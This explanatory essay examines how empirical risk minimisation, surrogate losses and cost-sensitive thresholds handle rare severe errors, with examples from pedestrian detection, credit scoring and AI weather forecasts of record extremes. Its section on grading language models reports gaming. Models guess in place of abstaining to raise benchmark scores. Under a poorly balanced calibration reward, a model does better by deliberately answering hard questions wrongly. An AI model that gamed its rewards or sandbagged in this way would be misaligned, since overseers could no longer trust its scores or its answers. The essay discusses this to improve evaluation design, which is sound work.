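# Where empirical risk minimisation falls short: cost functions, averages and rare severe errors in safety-critical machine learning

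## What empirical risk minimisation is, and what safety asks of it

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the principle of choosing, from a set of candidate models, the one with the smallest average loss on the training examples. Most systems that learn from labelled data, from spam filters to medical scan readers, follow it in some form. It works well when all errors are about equally harmful and there are many cases to average over. In some uses, though, a few errors do most of the harm, and a model with a low average loss can still make them.

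### Risk and empirical risk

A model here is a function h that takes an input x, such as the pixels of a scan, and returns a prediction h(x) of the correct answer y. A loss function L scores the prediction against the answer, and a higher score is worse. For numerical predictions, a common choice is the squared error, (h(x) − y)². For yes-or-no questions, where the model outputs a probability, the usual choice is log loss (also known as cross-entropy), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer.

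What a developer would like to minimise is the risk, the expected loss over all the cases the model could meet, each weighted by how often it comes up:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

The capital letters stand for a random case from the true distribution. Nobody knows that distribution, so nobody can compute R(h). What the developer does have is a set of m training examples, and the average loss on those is the empirical risk:

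R_emp(h) = (1/m) · [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Suppose two models estimate the probability that a patient has a disease, and the training set holds four patients.

| Patient | Has the disease? | Model A's probability | A's log loss | Model B's probability | B's log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | no | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
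| 4 | no | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | | 0.32 |

ERM picks model A. Model B did better on three of the four patients, but it gave a probability of only 30% to a disease that patient 3 had, and the extra log loss on that case outweighs its advantage on the other three. Real training sets are much larger, and there are far more candidate models, since every setting of a neural network's weights counts as one. Training therefore uses gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments to the weights that each lower the average loss slightly.

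### Why a low training average should mean low risk

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers developed the theory of when a low empirical risk implies a low risk. *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) sets out the ERM principle and the main results about it. In its setting, inputs are drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, a "supervisor" supplies the answers, and a learning machine chooses from a set of functions. Least squares and maximum likelihood, both much older, are special cases of ERM.

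If the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the future cases, the law of large numbers implies that a fixed model's average loss on them approaches its expected loss as the number of examples grows. But ERM searches through many models and keeps the one with the lowest average loss, and the wider the search, the more likely it is that this model's low loss is due to chance. A model that memorised the four patients above would have an empirical risk of zero and be useless on the fifth. ERM therefore needs a stronger condition, uniform convergence, which means that the gap between empirical risk and risk shrinks for all the candidate models at once. Vapnik stresses that this condition is necessary and sufficient for ERM to approach the lowest available risk as the number of examples grows.

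How fast the gap shrinks depends on how flexible the set of candidates is. Vapnik's measure of flexibility, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the candidates can sort into two classes in every possible way. For linear rules on n input variables it is n + 1. With m examples and a VC dimension of d, the true error rate of every candidate exceeds its training error rate by less than

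√( [d · (ln(2m/d) + 1) − ln η] / m )

with probability at least 1 − η. Take a linear rule with ten inputs, so that d = 11, and set η to 0.05. The margin is then about 27 percentage points with 1,000 examples and about 3.5 points with 100,000.

The probability in that statement is the chance that the developer drew a training set good enough for the bound to hold. It gives no guarantee about any single patient afterwards. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) shows that modern bounds have the same form. They limit the regret, which is the gap between the risk of the trained model and the lowest risk of any candidate. η often enters these bounds only through its logarithm, so near-certainty about the average takes little extra data.

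When examples are few relative to the flexibility of the candidates, the margin is too wide to ignore, and even a training error of zero is weak evidence of good performance on new examples. Vapnik's remedy is structural risk minimisation, in which the developer arranges the candidates in nested sets of growing flexibility, finds the lowest training error within each, and picks the set where training error plus margin is smallest. One way to do this is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is still routine in training neural networks. Vapnik's test case was digit recognition on a US postal database, with 9,709 training examples and 2,007 test examples. A five-layer network trained by plain ERM got 5.1% of the test digits wrong. Two refinements of ERM did better. A special form of weight decay cut the error to 4.1%, and a version that fitted its predictor separately in local regions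 of the input space reached 3.3%, against about 2.5% for people.

The approach spread because it turns the vague goal of predicting well into a number that a computer can minimise, and the developer can do this without knowing the true distribution. The bounds above hold for any distribution that stays fixed.

### Losses that stand in for errors

Zero-one loss is a simpler way to score a diagnosis than log loss. It counts mistakes, assigning 0 to a correct classification and 1 to a wrong one. It is useful to safety engineers because a two-class model's risk under this loss is exactly its probability of failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) connects this result to the highest failure probability that a system's safety objectives allow.

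The error count is hard to train on. If model B's probability for patient 3 rises from 0.30 to 0.40, B still makes one error, because the cut-off is 0.50. Gradient descent uses the derivative to find which small changes help, but the count's derivative is zero wherever it exists, as *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) points out. Other search methods don't solve the problem in general, because minimising the error count is computationally intractable for many sets of candidates, according to *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006).

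Log loss does reflect the change, falling from 1.20 to 0.92 on that patient. It is a surrogate, a loss that a computer can minimise in place of the one the developer cares about. Other surrogates for classification include the hinge loss, used in support vector machines, and the exponential loss, used in AdaBoost.

The swap is defensible only if a low surrogate risk implies few errors. Bartlett and colleagues proved that it does, for any surrogate that meets a mild condition on getting the more likely class right:

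ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess surrogate risk

"Excess" here means the amount above the lowest value that any function could achieve, and ψ is a function that one can calculate for each surrogate. For the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), which is nearly flat near zero, so a small excess surrogate risk can accompany a much larger excess error rate. A surrogate risk within 0.02 of the optimum guarantees only that the error rate is within about 20 percentage points of the best possible. To guarantee 2 points, the surrogate risk must be within 0.0002 of the optimum. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that this square-root relation holds generally for smooth surrogates of this kind. These are worst-case bounds, and the excess error is often smaller in practice.

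The older theory also assumed a free choice among all functions, but a real network can represent only some of them. Zhong's bounds account for this restriction, and *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) gave the first bounds of that type for log loss. The theory behind the standard training loss is now fairly well developed, but the low error rate it secures counts a harmless error the same as a fatal one.

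### What safety adds

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applied to machine learning a definition of safety from safety engineering, by the philosopher Niklas Möller and his colleagues. They define safety as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of unwanted outcomes that are bad enough to count as harm. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) developed this definition further.

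An unwanted outcome counts as a harm, and so as a safety matter, only if its cost reaches a certain threshold. Society sets this threshold differently in different fields, and tolerates far more deaths on the roads than in airliners. In engineering, risk is the expected cost of the outcome, which equals R(h) only if the loss L measures cost. Epistemic uncertainty is missing or incomplete knowledge of the probabilities, and possibly of what could go wrong.

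Low expected cost may not be enough for safety. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, argues that every evaluation of risk is itself an estimate, so defining safety as merely the inverse of risk leaves out how much the estimator doesn't know. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the example of a shipbuilder who proposes an unsinkable ship. The calculated probability of sinking is minute, and by the same calculation lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for its own mistakes. Many ordinary engineering habits also guard against errors in the estimate. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 safety principles from the engineering literature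 and found that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps to explain them.

Some decision theorists reject the distinction because they hold that a probability can capture any kind of ignorance, which would make uncertainty part of expected cost. Varshney and Alemzadeh mention this view but keep the two apart. The dispute has limited bearing on ERM. Even someone who puts a probability on everything would want to average over their doubts about whether the training data resemble real use, and the empirical risk averages only over the training data.

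The double demand is still current. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, call a model unsafe if its mean error is low but its worst losses are very large. They add that training against the worst losses is not enough by itself, because it requires knowing the true distribution, and estimates of it are least reliable in the tail, the small share of cases with the highest losses.

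Varshney and Alemzadeh do give ERM its due. Minimising an explicit objective lowers the probability of harm automatically, which is more than some other branches of engineering can count on. They have four objections to stopping there:

- The loss is an abstract distance between prediction and answer, with no reference to loss of life or anything else that people would call harm.
- The training examples may come from a different distribution than the cases in use, and sometimes nobody can identify the difference well enough to correct for it.
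- Even a faithful sample may contain no examples from large regions of rare cases, where the model's behaviour then depends entirely on assumptions in its design.
- A deployed system meets only finitely many cases, so its actual average loss may be much higher than its risk.

The point about finite cases fits a little awkwardly under the heading of uncertainty, because it concerns ordinary chance, which better knowledge of the distribution would not remove. If a model with a true error rate of 1% is used on twenty patients, there is an 18% chance of at least one error, and a single error makes the observed rate 5%. The objection is to averaging. The law of large numbers is a good reason to minimise an average when there are enough cases for the observed rate to come close to the true one, but a clinic's twenty patients are too few.

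Over a million clicks on a web portal, a model with a true error rate of 1% would almost certainly show an error rate between 0.97% and 1.03%. Varshney distinguishes two types of application, partly by this kind of scale and partly by the harm an error can do. Type A covers medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where a wrong prediction can do profound damage to someone's life, the system may make only a few predictions, and the data are often of doubtful relevance. Type B covers tasks such as setting the compression level of a video stream or choosing which news story to show on top. Errors in these tasks do little harm, the operator may have billions of data points, and large live experiments can settle most questions. Varshney considers ERM sufficient for Type B. He concedes that there is no prior reason to expect severe harm and high uncertainty to go together, and he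 supports the link with only a handful of examples.

Varshney and Alemzadeh revise the division to give three groups. Two raise safety issues. One covers physical systems under computer control, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, and the other covers tools that support decisions about people, such as parole or medical treatment. With surgical robots, the potential for serious harm can coincide with uncertainty, because the training data often come from well-trained surgeons performing elementary suturing gestures, and a real operation involves much more. The third group is "data products", such as advertising, media recommendation and spam filtering, to which the objections mostly do not apply.

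The exemption for data products is the weakest part of the scheme. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider a person who sees an advertisement for a lower-paying job instead of a higher-paying one and ends up worse off. They set this case aside because the harm is delayed and hypothetical. But the definition they borrowed sets a threshold for how bad an outcome is, but not for how soon it arrives. Delayed harm can still be severe, and an advertising system that causes severe harm has a safety problem even if it performs well on average over millions of clicks.

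## Choosing a cost function that reflects harm

One of Varshney and Alemzadeh's four objections to ERM is that the loss may have no connection with harm. A developer can respond by assigning a cost to each kind of error and minimising the average cost instead. The arithmetic is simple, but a realistic cost for a severe error requires more accuracy than ordinary training tends to provide, and people often disagree about the cost or cannot work it out.

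### Two detectors

A developer tests two pedestrian detectors on 1,000,000 driving scenes. In each scene, the car either brakes or drives on. The developer's cost function assigns 1 to a needless brake, 10,000 to a missed pedestrian and 0 to a correct decision.

| | Needless brakes | Missed pedestrians | Error rate | Mean cost per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 20,000 | 0 | 2% | 0.02 |
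| Detector B | 0 | 100 | 0.01% | 1.0 |

Detector B makes 200 times fewer errors, and detector A does 50 times less damage. A developer who counts errors picks B.

The figure of 10,000 is made up, but the ranking survives a good deal of disagreement about it. A's needless brakes cost 20,000 in total, and B's 100 misses cost more than that whenever one miss is worse than 200 needless brakes. Few people would dispute that. (Whether even a correctly priced average is enough for safety is a separate matter.)

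### From prices to a braking rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard account of how to turn such prices into decisions. It starts from a cost matrix, a table with the cost of each decision in each true situation:

| | No pedestrian | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | C_FN = 10,000 |
| Brake | C_FP = 1 | 0 |

FP stands for false positive, here a needless brake, and FN for false negative, a miss. Let p be the probability that a pedestrian is there. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP, and driving on has an expected cost of p · C_FN. Braking is cheaper when

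p · C_FN > (1 − p) · C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

With these costs, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, so the car should brake even when it is 99.9% certain that the road is clear. If both errors had the same cost, the threshold would be 0.5, the cut-off implicitly used by any classifier that maximises accuracy.

When correct decisions also have costs, the formula uses each error's cost minus the cost of the correct decision in the same situation. Elkan requires both differences to be positive. If one of them isn't, the same decision is best in every case and there is nothing to learn. Multiplying the whole matrix by a positive number, or adding a constant to every entry, changes no decision. The matrix's four entries affect decisions only through the threshold they set.

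Elkan also warns against measuring the entries of a cost matrix from different baselines. A well-known German data set on loan applicants came with a matrix that assigned a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer, and 0 to both correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal have to be equal. The matrix counts the profit missed by refusing a good customer as a cost of 1, but leaves out the same profit when the bank lends to one. Suppose the bank has four applicants, one for each entry in the matrix. It earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a net loss of 4. Four good loans would earn 4, which is 8 better, but the difference under the matrix is only 6.

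This mistake distorts only totals across different groups of applicants. Correcting the matrix changes neither the threshold (a default probability of one in six) nor the cost difference between two models on the same applicants. The braking matrix has a similar flaw. It assigns a cost of 0 to stopping for a real pedestrian, although this delays the car as much as stopping for nothing. Changing that 0 to 1 moves the threshold from 1/10,001 to 1/10,000.

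### Probabilities near zero

A threshold of 0.0001 is useful only if the model can distinguish a probability of 1 in 5,000 from one of 1 in 20,000, and ordinary training does little to ensure that. Suppose a pedestrian appears in 1 in 5,000 scenes of a certain kind, but the model puts the probability at 1 in 20,000. The car drives on, at an expected cost of 2.0 per scene, when braking would have cost 1.0. Correcting the probability would halve the cost but lower the average log loss on those scenes by only about 0.00013, much less than gradient descent can achieve by improving other predictions.

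Such errors are also hard to spot in testing. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, which a few hundred cases are enough to check roughly. But if the model gives a 0.01% probability of a pedestrian in each scene, a batch of 10,000 scenes should contain one pedestrian on average, and even if the model is exactly right, there is a 37% chance that the batch contains none.

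Elkan describes how two older methods distort probabilities. Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat every input as independent evidence, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although they mostly rank cases in the right order. Elkan advises keeping the ranking and finding the best cut-off by experiment. Decision trees sort cases into small groups, called leaves, and use the share of positives in each leaf as the probability. When one class is rare, the usual pruning step can shrink the tree to a single leaf that assigns every case to the common class, which makes the tree useless if missing the rare class does serious harm.

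A leaf with no positives would also give a probability of exactly zero, so developers smooth the estimate, typically to (k + 1)/(n + 2) for k positives among n cases. With 500 scenes and no pedestrians, the estimate is about 0.002, some twenty times the braking threshold. A leaf would need almost 10,000 pedestrian-free scenes before the car could drive on. In any smaller leaf, smoothing keeps the estimate above the threshold whatever the data are, so the car always brakes.

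### Thresholds or weights

The approach so far is to train a probability model in the usual way and apply the costs afterwards. A developer can instead include the costs in training by multiplying the loss on each example by the cost of getting that example wrong. Changing the mix of examples has the same effect. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of negative examples by p*/(1 − p*) makes a cut-off of 0.5 act like a threshold of p*. For the braking rule, that means keeping one pedestrian-free scene in 10,000.

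Elkan nonetheless recommends thresholding. Rebalancing has little effect on naive Bayes classifiers or on the growth of decision trees. Thresholding uses the data as they are and allows the costs to change later without retraining.

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out when this advice holds. If the set of candidate models contains the true probabilities, ERM with log loss converges on them as the data grow, and thresholding then gives the lowest possible expected cost for any misclassification costs. If the set does not contain them, every candidate is wrong somewhere, and which one is best depends on the misclassification costs. Log loss favours a good overall fit, but the decision depends only on whether p falls on the correct side of the threshold.

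In the main illustration, two overlapping clouds of points have different shapes, so the ideal boundary between them is a curve, but the model is limited to straight lines. The direction of the lowest-cost line changes with the ratio of the costs assigned to the two types of error, and the best lines at the two extremes are perpendicular. Changing the decision threshold can shift a line but can't rotate it.

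The practical gain from weighting is less clear. Dmochowski and colleagues compared the methods on records of 1,000 past loan applicants at a German bank, counting the profit or loss on each loan. Thresholding earned an average of 3.0 Deutschmarks per applicant and weighted training 19.8, but the standard errors were 18.1 and 14.7. They report a significant difference (p < 0.01) from a sign test, but this is weak evidence of higher average profit because the test counts only how often one method beats the other, not by how much. On the smaller of their other data sets, weighting brought no substantial benefit.

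Weighting also reduces the effective amount of data. If 1,000 of the million driving scenes contain a pedestrian and each has a weight of 10,000, they carry 91% of the total weight. The million scenes are then worth about 1,200 equally weighted ones by the usual formula, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. Dmochowski and colleagues warn that a complex model will overfit in this situation.

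Neither thresholding nor weighting the training loss is clearly better for a deep network. The network's flexibility makes it more plausible that it can represent the true probabilities, which favours thresholding. But the proof for thresholding assumes unlimited data, and a thousand pedestrians is a small sample. Weighting may have little effect on a network that can fit every training example.

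### Costs that depend on the situation

The braking matrix assigns 10,000 to every miss, whether the pedestrian is two metres in front of the car or on a pavement across the road. The theory does not require the same value for every miss. In Dmochowski and colleagues' version, the weight c(y, x) can vary with the input x as well as the true answer y.

Elkan's example is credit card fraud. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, at a cost of $20. Refusing a fraudulent one brings a benefit of $20, because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment of x dollars earns 2% of x, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of x. From these figures, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

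(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The threshold for blocking a payment is about 40% for $10, 15% for $100 and 2.3% for $5,000, so a level of suspicion high enough to block a large payment can be too low to block a small one.

In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch point out that standard losses such as log loss and squared error weight every example equally. Safety engineering often defines risk as exposure times severity, where exposure is how often a situation comes up. A faithful training set already reflects exposure, but severity has to be added, either by weighting the loss or by showing the model severe cases more often than they occur. For pedestrian detection, Abrecht and colleagues cite work by Lyssenko and others on how much each pedestrian matters for safety.

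In the braking example, severity weighting would give each scene its own threshold for braking. Suppose missing the pedestrian across the road has a cost of 10, because that person is unlikely to step out before the car has passed. The threshold would then be 1/11, or about 9%, and the car would no longer brake for every shadow on the far pavement. The cost of braking needlessly also varies. With a lorry close behind, it might be 100, which would raise the threshold for the pedestrian directly ahead from 0.01% to about 1%.

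The harm from a detector's error also depends on the rest of the car. In one of Abrecht and colleagues' examples, the detector mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that requires stopping, so the car still stops and the error does no harm. A developer who weights errors in the cost function by looking at the detector alone will put some effort into mistakes that don't matter.

### Disputed and missing prices

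Costs need not be monetary. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. But the formula requires all costs to be on one scale, and the people affected may disagree about how to convert them. Passengers and pedestrians, for example, may weigh errors differently because needless braking mostly affects passengers, while missed detections affect pedestrians.

The German credit matrix covers only the bank's losses. It leaves out the harm to a reliable applicant whom the bank turns away, who may lose the chance to buy a house or keep a business going. Suppose a regulator puts that harm at 4, on top of the bank's missed profit of 1. Both errors then cost 5, so with the same data and prediction task, the bank should refuse only applicants who are more likely than not to default, instead of everyone whose probability of default is above one in six.

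Because only the ratio of the two costs matters, we can work out which decisions a disagreement about it would affect. If estimates of the harm from a missed pedestrian range from 1,000 to 100,000 times that of a needless brake, the thresholds range from about 0.001 to 0.00001, and the parties disagree only about scenes where the probability of a pedestrian falls between those values. One practical argument for thresholding is that each party can apply its own threshold to the same probability model, whereas weighted training requires choosing a ratio before training starts.

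Costs are harder to set for errors that nobody has anticipated. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every property of the world that matters to an automated car. Their example is electric scooters, which are absent from many detection data sets, so a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. A cost matrix drawn up before scooters arrived would have no entry for this error. The right entry would depend on how the car uses the label, for instance to predict how fast the person will move.

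### Weather models and record extremes

A loss that developers choose for convenience can hide the extremes that users care about. For example, many AI weather models learn from decades of past weather by minimising squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high has a 20% chance of being 40 °C and an 80% chance of being 30 °C, and the local record is 38 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 32 °C, which will not occur and does not show the 20% chance of breaking the record.

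Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested several leading AI models against HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They defined a record as a value beyond anything seen at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017, which gave 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone. Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all cases, but HRES did better on the records at almost all lead times. The AI models underestimated heat records, and their underestimates grew as temperatures went further past the old record.

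In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted misses and false alarms in 2022 for HRES and three AI models. The false alarm columns give the share of a model's record forecasts that did not come true.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
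| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

HRES and Aurora differ in much the same way as detectors A and B. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES missed 47 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora missed 73 and raised 11. By these counts, HRES is the better forecast for anyone who considers a missed heat record more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. For wind, the break-even ratio is about 2. An emergency service would probably put the ratio well above that.

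The standard metrics also weight misses against false alarms, usually without stating the weights. Squared error computed only on the cases where a record occurred does not penalise false alarms, and HRES scores best on it. A weighted squared error designed for extremes penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss with the forecast and observed values swapped, and the AI models score best on it at longer lead times. Biegert and colleagues caution that this metric may not suit users for whom a missed hazard is the worse error. They also found that all the models had roughly similar information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather had somewhat less. The rankings differed mainly because of calibration.

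Zhang and colleagues read their results as evidence that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolating beyond their training data. Two later papers dispute this. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that muted extremes follow directly from a loss that targets the mean, whereas HRES simulates one possible course of the weather and so does not pull forecasts towards the mean. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) adds that even an ideal forecast of the mean would fall further short as the selected cases became more extreme. Zhang and colleagues had partly guarded against this effect by also selecting cases in which the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still performed better. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the comparison, the ranking for temperature depended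 on which reconstruction of the actual weather they treated as the truth. HRES kept a consistent lead only for the strength of record winds. The choice of loss therefore seems to account for much of the AI models' weakness on heat, while the case for a structural problem is stronger for wind.

### Training on probabilistic scores

If the loss is the problem, a different loss should help. Several newer models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts meant to cover the possible outcomes, and some of them train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble it is

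(average distance between the members and the outcome) − ½ · (average distance between the members)

and lower is better. The subtracted term rewards spread, so putting every member at the mean no longer pays. In the example above, an ensemble with all its members at 32 °C has an expected score of 3.2. One with a fifth of its members at 40 °C and the rest at 30 °C scores 1.6, the lowest expected score available. Scores that are best in expectation for the true probabilities are called proper.

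*AIFS-CRPS* (2024) introduced a model of this kind from the European Centre that beat the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times up to medium range. Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, a CRPS-trained model, the figure was 9–17%. Its three-day forecasts of whether a record would fall also had a 24% better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

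The physics ensemble also shows that a forecast can be well calibrated for ordinary events but not for rare ones. Temperatures in the hottest tenth of the historical range occurred 14% more often than it forecast, and record heat occurred 48% more often. The frequency of records was within about 3% of WeatherNext 2's forecast. A standard statistical correction of the physics ensemble reduced the share of records that exceeded every member's forecast to 9–16%, but records then occurred 28% less often than forecast.

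Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble. For record heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better on a tail-weighted CRPS. For wind, three scored 16–19% better and one scored 29% worse. Much of the gain on heat, including about 99% of WeatherNext 2's, came from giving low probabilities to records that didn't happen. When a heat record was broken, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics ensemble's. For heat far beyond the record, the physics ensemble forecast 8 times as many cases as occurred, the opposite of the shortfall that Wessel and colleagues found for records in general. Calibration for such extreme heat remains uncertain, because the two teams used different grids and reconstructions of the weather, and only 28 such cases occurred.

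We cannot yet attribute the newer models' results to the loss alone, because these models also differ from the older ones in their training data, design and starting conditions. Van Velthoven and colleagues say that they did not isolate the effect of probabilistic training. Such training does provide a probability, though, so a city that thinks a missed heatwave is 50 times as bad as a false alarm can act when the probability reaches 2%, and a farmer with different costs can choose another threshold.

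### Grading language models

The same arithmetic applies to language models that make things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep doing this partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess can therefore gain a point but never lose one, so abstaining is never the best choice. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading. The tenth gave partial credit, but an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts.

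Suppose a model reliably answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. It scores 68 on average if it guesses and 60 if it answers "I don't know" instead, so a developer choosing by score keeps the version that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the confidence level t in the instructions. A model that is right with probability p then expects

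p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p > t. This is Elkan's threshold again, with t/(1 − t) as the price of a wrong answer relative to a missed right one. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for t = 0.9. At t = 0.75, the guesser in the example drops from 68 points to −28, and the honest model keeps its 60.

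Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They settle for a stated threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one, since a model can adapt to whichever threshold it is given. Under this scheme, abstaining can score better than guessing, but the grade still does not reflect harm. As they acknowledge, their framework treats all errors as equally large, so a wrong birthday carries the same penalty as a wrong drug dose. The paper is also mostly theoretical and does not test whether models trained under the new grading would invent less.

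When the right penalty for a wrong answer is unknown, one option is to average over many penalties. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method in which the model states a confidence p with each answer, and the reward is the average over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. This reward is 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, which is a point for being right minus the squared error of the stated confidence. But an even average over thresholds gives almost no weight to the cases with the highest stakes. If a wrong answer is 10,000 times as bad as no answer, the threshold should be about 0.9999, and only 0.01% of the weight lies above that.

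The balance between the two parts of such a reward also matters. If the model can answer a question with probability q, an honest attempt with honest confidence earns q² on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing. The honest attempt therefore earns more, but only slightly more on hard questions. If the developer doubles the weight on calibration, the honest attempt earns 2q² − q, which is negative whenever q is below one half. The model then does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer to every question that it would probably get wrong anyway. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this kind of effect on practical data sets. Models trained with poorly designed rewards were less accurate than models trained for accuracy alone, and the drop was concentrated on the harder questions.

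## How a good average can hide severe errors

Suppose everyone accepts the cost function, which assigns 1 to a needless brake and 10,000 to a missed pedestrian. A developer tests two more detectors on 1,000,000 driving scenes.

| | Needless brakes | Missed pedestrians | Total cost | Mean cost per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Detector D | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

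The mean costs are equal, so a developer who goes by them could toss a coin. Many people would choose C all the same. They may have a reason that the average leaves out, or they may not really believe that a miss is only 10,000 times as bad as a needless brake. (To keep sampling error out of the argument, treat the counts as the detectors' true rates.)

### The case for calling them equal

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the four conditions on a person's preferences that the theorem needs:

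- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if Y is at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y, then Z is at least as good as X.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if Y is at least as good as X, this stays true when both carry the same chance of turning into some third outcome instead.

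Anyone who meets all four conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. Cost is negative utility.

On this account, a developer who gives a miss 10,000 times the weight of a needless brake is indifferent between one certain needless brake and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a miss. In any given scene, detector C has a 1% chance of braking needlessly. Independence allows the developer to replace that needless brake with the equally bad gamble. The result is a one-in-a-million chance of a miss (1% of 1 in 10,000), which is the risk detector D carries. A developer who accepts both the weight and independence therefore cannot prefer C to D.

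The cost assigned to a miss already reflects any reluctance to gamble with lives, because it is derived from choices between gambles. A person who still prefers C probably thinks that a miss is worse than 10,000 needless brakes, and can raise the cost accordingly. If a miss counts as 100,000 needless brakes, D's mean cost is 0.1, ten times C's, so the developer would choose C while still minimising an average.

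The theorem does not fully justify this use, though. It concerns one person's preferences, and the utilities it yields cannot be compared between people. Passengers put up with the needless braking and a pedestrian suffers the miss, so somebody has to decide on other grounds how to weigh one harm against the other. The theorem also applies to outcomes as a whole, whereas mean cost adds up the costs of separate scenes. A person can satisfy all four conditions and still consider two misses in one day more than twice as bad as one.

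### Guessed prices

A common reply is that any cost assigned to a catastrophe is a guess. Varshney and Alemzadeh think it nearly impossible to list all the outcomes of a typical computer-controlled physical system, let alone ask people what cost to assign to each. Accident statistics are little help, because the public tolerates far more deaths on the roads than in airliners.

A wrong estimate of the cost of a miss matters much more for D than for C. If the true cost is between 1,000 and 100,000, D's mean cost is between 0.001 and 0.1, while C's stays at 0.01. A developer who thinks the two extremes equally likely should use their average, 50,500, which makes D's mean cost about five times C's. Doubt about the cost of a miss can therefore be a good reason to choose C, but only when the estimate could be too low by more than it could be too high. Ordinary averaging already takes this doubt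 into account, so the disagreement here is about the cost function.

### Losses that later gains cannot repair

A car could not act on the view that no amount of unnecessary braking avoided could outweigh a pedestrian's death. With an infinite cost for a miss, the braking threshold is zero, so the car would stop whenever there was any chance of a pedestrian. This view is the extreme form of the objection that smooth journeys do not make up for a death, and it amounts to rejecting continuity. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, at a tiny risk of being run over.

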